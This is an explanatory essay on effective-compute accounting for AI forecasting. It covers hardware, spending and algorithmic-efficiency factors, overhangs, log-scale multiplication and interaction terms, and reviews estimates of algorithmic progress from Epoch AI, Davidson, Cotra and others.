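# Effective-compute accounting and the claim that AI gains compound

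## What effective compute is and what goes into it

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, scaled up to account for better methods. If a laboratory finds a way to train a model with a fifth of the arithmetic an older method would have needed, each of its operations counts as five of the old ones. Forecasters like the measure because it lets them count bigger computers and better ideas in the same unit.

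Current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training runs data through the network and adjusts those numbers to improve the output. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total count. In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, put the training compute of Google's language model PaLM at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People mostly count amounts this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. FLOP is a quantity, and is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed.

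A developer who wants more effective compute can spend more money, buy hardware that does more arithmetic per dollar, or use methods that need less arithmetic for the same result. Written out:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the first two factors, dollars and FLOP per dollar, gives training compute in FLOP by definition. Algorithmic efficiency is the compute that a reference algorithm would need to reach the model's level of capability, divided by the compute the model actually took. The reference algorithm therefore has an efficiency of 1. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses the methods of 2020 as the reference, so one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. This factor assumes that a single number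 can express how much better one method is than another, which could turn out to be false.

### Inside the hardware factor

FLOP per dollar looks like one quantity but contains four:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds of use ÷ chip price

The speed and price of AI chips tend to rise together, but speed has risen faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares two flagship chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. The P100 of 2016 cost $5,700, and the H100 of 2022 cost $34,000. The H100 costs six times as much and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it is roughly a hundred times as fast. Part of that gain came from lower-precision arithmetic. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room to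 go lower.

Across chip generations, performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Epoch AI separately estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, doubling about every 21 months. The two figures need not conflict, since the faster one covers only recent years and is based on the chips buyers actually bought.

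The speed on a chip's datasheet is a peak that real training seldom reaches. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series written for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, explains why. Chips are often idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. The work does not divide perfectly, so ten chips rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion FLOP/s in total. The software that translates a program into instructions for the chip also rarely produces the most efficient ones. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast is discussed below, assumed that training would achieve about a third of peak speed.

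The longer a chip's owner keeps it busy, the more FLOP each dollar of its price buys. For Nvidia's V100 and later leading designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Most estimates leave out running costs. *Transformative AI and Compute* defends this with a rough calculation for one Nvidia A100 system, which would use about $6,800 of electricity a year against a purchase price of $200,000 to $300,000.

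An invented training run shows how the components of effective compute combine. Its numbers are round and exclude electricity, buildings and staff.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% |
| Working life | 10⁸ seconds (a little over three years) |
| Arithmetic per chip over its life | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Price of one chip | $40,000 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁸ |
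| Spending on the run | $10 million |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 5 |
| Effective compute | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The $10 million in the table is the cost of the chip time used in the run. A laboratory could do this run on 2,500 chips in 10⁷ seconds, just under four months. Those chips cost $100 million, and the run uses up a tenth of their working life. Counting their full purchase price as spending would give ten times the dollars and a tenth of the FLOP per dollar, so the total would still be 10²⁵ FLOP.

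Either convention works, but mixing them causes trouble when the length of training runs changes. If the laboratory runs the same 2,500 chips for eight months, training compute doubles. Spending also doubles if it is measured by chip time, but it stays the same if it is measured by purchases, so the second convention needs a separate factor for run length. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which reviews the main forecasts in this tradition, lists run length separately, alongside willingness to spend and the price of compute, and notes that the earlier forecasts had ignored it.

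### How forecasters came to use it

The three-way split became familiar through Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra wanted to know when a developer might be able to afford the compute needed to train such a system. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain and its evolution as yardsticks. The median estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ FLOP for one yardstick to 10⁴¹ for another. Cotra then used the three factors to estimate when anyone could pay for the training.

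According to Epoch AI's summary of the report (Cotra gave feedback on the summary), the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a cap. Multiplying spending by computation per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency gave the compute available in any given year, in units of 2020 FLOP. Comparing that with the requirement gave a median date of about 2050.

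Growth in FLOP per dollar can itself be broken down into factors that multiply. *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces Cotra's sketch of how FLOP per dollar might rise about 144-fold in roughly twenty years through five individually unsurprising gains: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three separate factors of 2 from cheaper production.

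Davidson used the same framework to ask instead how long it will take, once AI can readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, until it can perform all of them. Effective compute is software times physical compute, where "software" covers all improvements in algorithms. Physical compute is dollars times FLOP per dollar, which gives the identity above, and the growth rates of the three factors add. The answer therefore depends on how much more effective compute is needed and how fast it grows. Davidson's best guess is that four more orders of magnitude are needed, with anything from one to eight plausible. In a simple version of the calculation, where AI does not help with research, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition takes eight years. In the full simulation, where AI speeds up work on software and hardware and raises spending,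 the median is about three years. The factors multiply in both versions. The transition is shorter in the simulation mainly because each factor grows faster, and partly because the median case requires a somewhat smaller increase in effective compute.

That is a lot to represent with one number. As Astral Codex Ten put it in an earlier essay on Davidson's report, the framework ranks all present and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale. Davidson acknowledges that it assumes some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods, and that algorithmic progress only lowers that amount. The framework also has no term for data.

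So far, the forecasts have erred more in their inputs than in their arithmetic. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, which draws on a 2025 review by John Crox using Epoch AI's figures, puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. That estimate is uncertain, but the disagreement is about the size of one factor, and nobody in this exchange proposed combining the factors differently.

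The definition has hardly changed since. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho defines effective compute as training compute times the "compute efficiency gain". The newsletter gives its writers' own views, but Epoch AI's overview page, *AI software progress*, also describes efficiency gains as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Unlike Davidson, Ho says explicitly that the gain can come from better data as well as better algorithms, and suspects that "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for it.

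### A line that moves sideways

The definition is based on a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right is a tenfold increase. The vertical axis shows capability, for which Ho suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Models of increasing size trained with one fixed method form a rising line. When the method improves, every level of capability needs less compute, so the whole line moves to the left.

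The line moves left by the logarithm of the efficiency gain. In the invented run above, an algorithmic efficiency of 5 puts the new line 0.7 orders of magnitude to the left of the reference line. The new method therefore reaches the same capability with a fifth of the compute. It also reaches more capability with the same compute, so the run of 10²⁵ FLOP matches what the reference algorithm would reach only at 5 × 10²⁵. In symbols, if the reference algorithm reaches capability f(log C) with training compute C, then a method with efficiency A reaches f(log C + log A).

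All of this requires the two lines to be parallel, so that A is the same for a small experiment as for the largest run in the world and an algorithm has a single efficiency. If the new line is steeper or flatter than the old one, the gap between them depends on where one measures it, and the third factor in the identity is no longer independent of the other two. Ho says the parallel version is an oversimplification.

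Ho also points out a case in which the two ways of reading the graph give different results. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the largest run to date used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation makes it possible to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't show anyone how to surpass them with another 10²⁵ FLOP. The line moves left only at capability levels that larger models have already reached.

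### Overhangs

An overhang is a stock of some input to AI that is available but not yet in use. *Transformative AI and Compute*, citing work by Dafoe from 2018, adds that a large amount becomes usable at once when whatever was blocking its use is removed. The paper gives the example of chips, many of which can do more arithmetic per second than their memory and connections can supply data for. Better connections alone would therefore release computing power that the owners have already paid for. In the accounting above, this would count as a rise in the share of peak speed achieved.

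Overhangs can also be much larger. Davidson considers a world in which the biggest training run uses only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, so a developer could scale up very quickly by claiming a bigger share. This hardware overhang would enter the identity through spending. An algorithmic overhang would consist of known methods that nobody has yet applied to a large model, and a data overhang would consist of useful data that nobody has yet trained on. The identity has no separate factor for data. Under Ho's definition, data's contribution counts as algorithmic efficiency, but if the developer pays for extra computation to process the data, some of that contribution shows up as training compute.

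Effective-compute accounting multiplies the gains from hardware, algorithms and data. The claim at issue is that overhangs in all three, released together, would yield more than this product. Suppose, for illustration, that idle chips would give a developer ten times the training compute, unused methods would make training five times as efficient, and unused data would double the efficiency again. Multiplying these already gives a hundredfold gain, so the claim adds something only if the true gain would be larger.

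## Why the factors add in logarithms and a large product is no surprise

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Taking the base-10 logarithm of both sides of the identity gives

log(effective compute) = log(dollars spent) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

Growth works the same way. If spending grows by a factor of s in a year, FLOP per dollar by p and algorithmic efficiency by a, then effective compute grows by a factor of s × p × a, or log s + log p + log a orders of magnitude. This is why Davidson could add the growth rates. Annual percentages can't simply be added. If two factors each grow by 50% a year, their product grows by 125%, not 100%.

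Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, has the cost of training frontier models rising 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. With an illustrative 3× for algorithms, whose true rate is much less certain, one year looks like this:

| Factor | Growth in one year | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
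| Algorithmic efficiency (illustrative) | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15.6× | 1.19 |

The spending figure is higher than it used to be. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated growth of 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using 2.4× for spending and rounding the chip figure to 1.5× gives 10.8× a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude. The leading developers' accounts suggest that the faster pace is believable. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists compute spending growth of fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though those totals also include research and serving customers, so they do not show what a single training run costs.

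### Checking the product against measured compute

Spending times FLOP per dollar should equal training compute. The rates above multiply to 5.2× a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5× a year since 2020. The older spending estimate fits much less well, giving about 3.6× and leaving a factor of 1.4 a year unexplained.

Part of that gap probably comes from comparing different periods. The older spending trend starts in 2016, the compute trend in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. In Epoch AI's version of the 2.4× series, only about half of the spending went on AI chips, and the rest went on other hardware and energy. This split affects the growth rate only if it changed over time. Developers may also have got closer to their chips' peak speed. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had data, the share of peak speed achieved rose about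 1.1-fold a year, enough to explain a little over a quarter of the gap.

The close match with the newer figure is not strong evidence either. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chip trend runs from 36% to 66% a year, so the product could range from 4.8× to 5.8× even with no error in the spending estimate. The older cost series spread the price of a cluster over the training period. If the newer one does the same, the cost and compute estimates share some inputs, and part of the agreement comes from that overlap.

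A cleaner comparison uses the same chips in the same quarters. In Epoch AI's sales table, spending on AI chips rises by a factor of 2.7 in constant dollars, from $22.4 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Average performance per dollar rises by a factor of 2.5, and the total computing power sold rises by a factor of 6.6, which is the product of the two before rounding. The product must match because performance per dollar is computing power divided by dollars. Between those two quarters, computing power grew 2.9× a year, while Epoch AI's fitted trend since 2024, which runs into 2026, is 2.5× a year. The two rates differ because they were calculated over different dates and by different methods.

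Missing data can do the same. Epoch AI also split training compute into the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the run, and fitted a trend to each:

| Component | Growth per year | Share of growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 33% |

These rates multiply to 3.6× a year, about 14% less than the 4.2× measured growth in training compute. The gap doesn't show that the components were reinforcing one another, because each trend came from a somewhat different set of models, as many models lacked one of the figures. When Epoch AI multiplied the components model by model, using only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement.

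Logarithms also make it easy to see what happens when one component stalls. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced its contribution of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, compute growth would fall from 0.70 to 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, or from 5× to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips.

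### Three tenfold gains at once

Suppose a developer has idle chips, unused methods and unused data, and each of these overhangs is worth a factor of ten. Using all three would multiply effective compute by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. That would be a very large jump, with about three years of ordinary progress arriving at once at the older rate of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, or two and a half years at the newer rate.

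It looks mysterious to anyone who adds the multipliers. Ten plus ten plus ten is 30, and next to 30 a result of 1,000 seems to call for some hidden synergy. The sum is slightly wrong even as a sum, because a tenfold gain adds only nine units to a starting level of one. Three such gains add 27, for a total of 28. Multiplying out the brackets shows where the other 972 units come from:

(1 + 9)³ = 1 + 3 × 9 + 3 × 81 + 729 = 1,000

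Three overhangs that each multiply the total by ten take it from 1 to 1,000, which can be written as 1 + 3 × 9 + 3 × 81 + 729. The 3 × 9 is what the overhangs would add separately. Each 81 comes from a pair of overhangs, because one also multiplies the nine units that the other added. The 729 requires all three. The 81s and the 729 make up 97% of the total, even though each overhang still just multiplies what is already there by ten, as it would alone.

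The order of release does not affect the total. Take the previous section's example, with a factor of ten from chips, five from methods and two from data. If the chips come first and the data last, effective compute goes from 1 to 10, then 50, then 100. In the reverse order it goes from 1 to 2, then 10, then 100. Chips add 9 units in the first case and 90 in the second, so crediting each overhang with the units it added would greatly favour whichever came last. In logarithms, the chips contribute one order of magnitude either way.

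Three releases that each bring a tenfold gain produce a 1,000-fold gain in total, whether they come on one day or over three years. Spreading them out only delays when the developer reaches the higher levels, assuming the size of each gain does not depend on when it comes.

The step from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 is a historical example involving chips alone. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes it as the release of a compute overhang. OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to using a whole data centre, and training compute rose from about 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At Aschenbrenner's long-run rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that 75-fold increase would have taken nearly four years, but it took a little over one. An overhang can be used up only once, so GPT-4 needed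 a new and much bigger cluster, and the next 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude took almost three years.

### What "compounding" can mean

People use "compounding" for several different processes, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

Sometimes "compound" just means that factors multiply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives OpenAI as an example. The company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more computation per watt, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. For the industry as a whole, the newsletter combines 70% annual growth in spending with chips that become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives 2.2-fold annual growth in computing capacity, within the newsletter's rough forecast of two- to threefold.

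Aschenbrenner's essay makes the same calculation in logarithms and calls it "counting the OOMs", short for orders of magnitude. It adds half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms, and forecasts that effective compute will grow roughly 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. Four years at those rates would give four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, which is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, below the forecast. Getting to five requires either using the higher of the essay's two figures for compute growth or counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is closer to five years.

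Compounding can also mean growth like interest, where a quantity is multiplied by the same factor every year. Training compute has grown 5× a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's newsletter shows how such growth runs into limits. If two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. They cannot keep up that pace much longer, because their share cannot exceed 100%.

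The strongest meaning of "compound" is feedback, where a higher level of one factor makes another grow faster. Davidson's simulation for Open Philanthropy includes this feedback. With best-guess inputs, the model takes about 12 years to cross the gap of four orders of magnitude if AI does not help with research, and about five years if it does. AI's help raises average growth from about 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and makes the growth curve bend upwards on a logarithmic scale.

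The first two processes can easily occur together without feedback. Spending, chips and algorithms could each grow at a steady rate for unrelated reasons, and effective compute would still grow 15.6-fold every year. Neither this steady growth nor a one-off 1,000-fold jump is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Accelerating growth would be better evidence, but something outside AI, such as a rush of new investment, might still be the cause.

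### The interaction term

To test whether overhangs released together yield more than their product, compare the joint gain G with the gains g₁, g₂ and g₃ that each would bring alone from the same starting point:

interaction term = log G − (log g₁ + log g₂ + log g₃)

With three tenfold overhangs, a joint gain of 1,000 gives an interaction term of zero. A joint gain of 2,000 gives +0.3, and one of 500 gives −0.3. Zero is the baseline, so anyone who claims that gains compound to more than their product has to explain why the term would be positive.

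The effective-compute identity holds for any value of the interaction term, so it can't be used to determine that value. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold at today's scale, but twentyfold for a developer with ten times the chips. Using the method and the extra chips together raises effective compute 200-fold, which satisfies the identity because 10 × 20 = 200. But each change alone would raise it only tenfold, for a product of 100, so the interaction term is log₁₀(200/100), or about +0.3. Whether real methods behave like this is an empirical question.

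Epidemiologists face the same problem when two exposures cause a disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate it with data on the risk of lung cancer:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Compared with non-smokers who had no asbestos exposure, smoking alone adds 0.84 percentage points of risk and asbestos alone adds 0.56. Together they add 4.39 points, about three more than the sum, so the interaction is positive on an additive scale. But smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the effects multiplied, both together would multiply it by about 53. The actual figure is 41, which is 0.78 times the product, so the interaction is negative on a multiplicative scale, at about −0.11 in base-10 logarithms.

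Two factors can also interact on one scale but not on the other. In an invented example from the tutorial, the probability of an outcome is 2% with neither factor, 4% with one, 5% with the other and 10% with both. Separately the factors multiply the probability by 2 and by 2.5, and together they multiply it by 5, so they don't interact on the multiplicative scale. They do interact on the additive scale, because adding their separate increases of two and three percentage points to the original 2% gives only 7%, three points below the actual 10%.

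A line of algebra shows why this has to happen. Start from a level of 1 and let two changes multiply it by a and b. If they simply multiply, the result is ab. If their separate gains simply added, it would be a + b − 1. The difference is

ab − (a + b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1)

This is zero only if a or b equals 1, so that one change does nothing. For two tenfold gains it is 81, as in the expansion above. So two improvements that multiply will always show a positive interaction on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol call merely finding an interaction on some scale "relatively uninteresting", because it only means that both factors have an effect. The medical review *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example in which two drugs interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. By that standard, better chips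 and better algorithms would almost certainly interact.

The additive scale is still useful for comparing absolute gains. VanderWeele and Knol reinterpret their invented percentages as cure rates, with and without a drug, for patients of two genotypes. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups. But 100 doses cure three extra people in the group that starts at 2%, and six in the group that starts at 4%, so a doctor with only 100 doses should give them to the second group. Similarly, a method that triples efficiency adds 2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP for a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and only a tenth as much for one with 10²⁴. That difference matters when deciding which developer would gain the most effective FLOP. It doesn't affect whether a joint release would exceed the product, because both developers get a factor of three.

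Whether gains interact depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the choice between adding and multiplying. Gains that don't interact in effective compute may still interact in a benchmark score or in the number of tasks a model can do, especially if success depends on crossing a threshold.

### Correlated factors

Factors can also be correlated, which is different from interacting. Enthusiastic investors might pay for both more chips and more researchers, for instance, so that spending and algorithmic efficiency both turn out higher than expected. Effective compute is still the product of its factors, but the forecast is less certain. Suppose the forecast for each of three factors has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 0.52, or a factor of 3.3 in either direction. If they move together perfectly,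 it is 0.9, or a factor of 8. When the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, this correlation leaves the median forecast unchanged but raises the average, because the highest outcomes become much larger.

In Davidson's simulations, smaller gaps in effective compute tend to go with faster progress across them. If AI that can do all cognitive tasks is easier to build than expected, the remaining gap tends to be smaller. Developers also tend to cross it faster, because the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips and has plenty of room to grow. This correlation widens the range of possible transition times, which runs from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 years at the 90th.

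## How the algorithmic factor is measured

Researchers can estimate training compute from chip counts, run lengths and published model details. They have no comparable data for algorithmic efficiency, so they mostly infer it by subtraction. They measure how much capability has grown, estimate how much of that growth the extra compute would have produced alone, and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists measure productivity in much the same way. In 1957 Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of American output and treated the remainder as technical progress. Both remainders also include the effects of anything the calculation left out or measured badly.

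Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out the subtraction as a single formula. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. If time horizon depends only on effective compute, then

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of training compute

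where all growth rates are logarithmic. The elasticity is the percentage rise in time horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 0.45, using two families of models whose members differ in size but share a training method.

As a rough example of the formula, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.454, that growth requires nearly 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows fourfold, algorithmic progress has to account for the remaining factor of 3.4. This factor depends heavily on the elasticity, falling to 1.8× at an elasticity of 0.6 and rising to 7.4× at 0.35. The paper's own data gave an algorithmic factor of 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

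This method assumes that effective compute is a product and solves for the algorithmic factor, so it can't test whether the factors multiply. A test would need four observations, like the four cells of the lung cancer table: old and new methods, each with a little compute and with a lot. We mostly have only two of them, old methods with little compute and new methods with a lot. For example, nobody trained the language models of 2014 with the amounts of compute used in 2023. Without the other two observations, any interaction between methods and scale goes into the residual and looks like ordinary algorithmic progress.

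### From a fixed target to a fitted scaling law

An early approach fixed a level of performance and tracked how the compute needed to reach it fell. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is equivalent to a 1.7× efficiency gain each year.

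Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on the target. If the target is easy, the early models would have reached it with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. The early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The choice of target can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold. If the old and new methods gave parallel lines on the capability graph, every target would give the same estimate apart from noise.

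Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted one equation to many models instead. They started from a known scaling law for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The main version of the model sets E to zero because the data were not sufficient to determine it.

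The next step was to let methods improve over time. The equation replaces N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with a model's publication date:

effective N = N × e^(nt), effective D = D × e^(dt)

where t is the time in years since a reference date. A model published a year later thus behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really did. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute is proportional to the product of the two effective quantities, and its growth rate from better algorithms is n + d. The paper's central coefficients imply n of about 0.06 and d of about 0.90. Together they make 0.96, or 2.6× a year.

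Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models and had enough information on about 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Each of these had a score on at least one of three standard text datasets. After trying around 90 versions of the equation, they found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, which later writers usually round to 3×.

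The sum of n and d is much better established than either value alone. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, because raising one and lowering the other fitted the data almost as well. The method also can't separate more efficient use of data from improvements in the data itself.

The equation so far assumes that progress leaves the exponents α and β alone, so that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues checked this by letting the exponents change over time, and tested each version on models held out of the fit:

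| How algorithms improve | Best average squared error on held-out models |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.0631 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| Growing effective parameters and data (main model) | 0.0486 |
| Both | 0.0486 |

The version with only changing exponents did no better than one that assumed no progress. In the combined version, most of the estimated progress still came from effective parameters and data, and the authors concluded that changing exponents had a small effect. But the combined version fitted as well as the main one, so the data could not rule out some scale dependence. The data were also poorly suited to detecting it, because about 80% of the models with known compute fell between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and algorithmic improvements tended to arrive together with larger compute budgets.

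### Later estimates

Most later estimates are higher, partly because they include some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modelled it as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

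where b stands for the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

The range was 1× to 50×, mostly because estimates of k varied. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4×, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20×. Tracking the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, gave a rate of 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. According to the paper, k might change as algorithms improve, but there was not enough data to test this.

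In 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach fixed capability levels falls. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. The compute requirement fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year in a weighted average. Such lines often rest on very few models, and one of Scher's fell 30,000× a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly drop continued for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

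In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho reviews these figures and guesses 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho finds the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all point to fast progress by coincidence. This argument is reasonable, though the methods share some weaknesses. One check compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute. gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which suggests 2× to 5× a year.

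| Estimate | Method | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×; 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Residual from time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Residual from combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× (median) | 2–200×, around a best guess of 20× |
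| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2–50× |

Other work from 2026 has not settled the size of the algorithmic factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6×, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the 6× estimate but uses a deliberately conservative total of 10× a year for effective compute. Dividing out 1.5× for hardware and 2.5× for investment leaves about 2.7× for algorithms. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) quoted a range of 3× to 60×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published in late October, finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input to the paper's model.

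Training compute grows fivefold a year, so an algorithmic factor of 10× instead of 3× would mean effective compute grows 50-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

### What else ends up in the residual

The 2024 model assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimates. Laboratories can see from small experiments how good their methods are, and they choose how much compute and data to use accordingly. The quality of their methods, which the researcher can't see, may therefore be correlated with the size of their training runs.

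The bias could go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. But better methods might let a laboratory release the leading model with less data. Larger datasets would then tend to accompany worse methods, and the regression would underestimate the effect of data and overstate algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much the laboratories are assumed to differ.

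Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study's estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while the study found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that it could be about nine times too high. Because the correction applies to the logarithmic growth rate, growth in effective data would fall from 0.90 a year (about 2.5×) to 0.10 (roughly 10%). Selection may not be the cause of the gap in β, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute to the range of model sizes in their data. As a remedy, Whitfill prefers experiments that vary compute or algorithms independently, as Gundlach and colleagues later did on a small scale.

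Distilled models cause a different problem, because the usual count of training compute leaves out the larger "teacher" model whose outputs they were trained on. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. The thirtyfold figure is right only for a developer who already has the teacher. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models for this reason, but developers don't always disclose which of their models are distilled.

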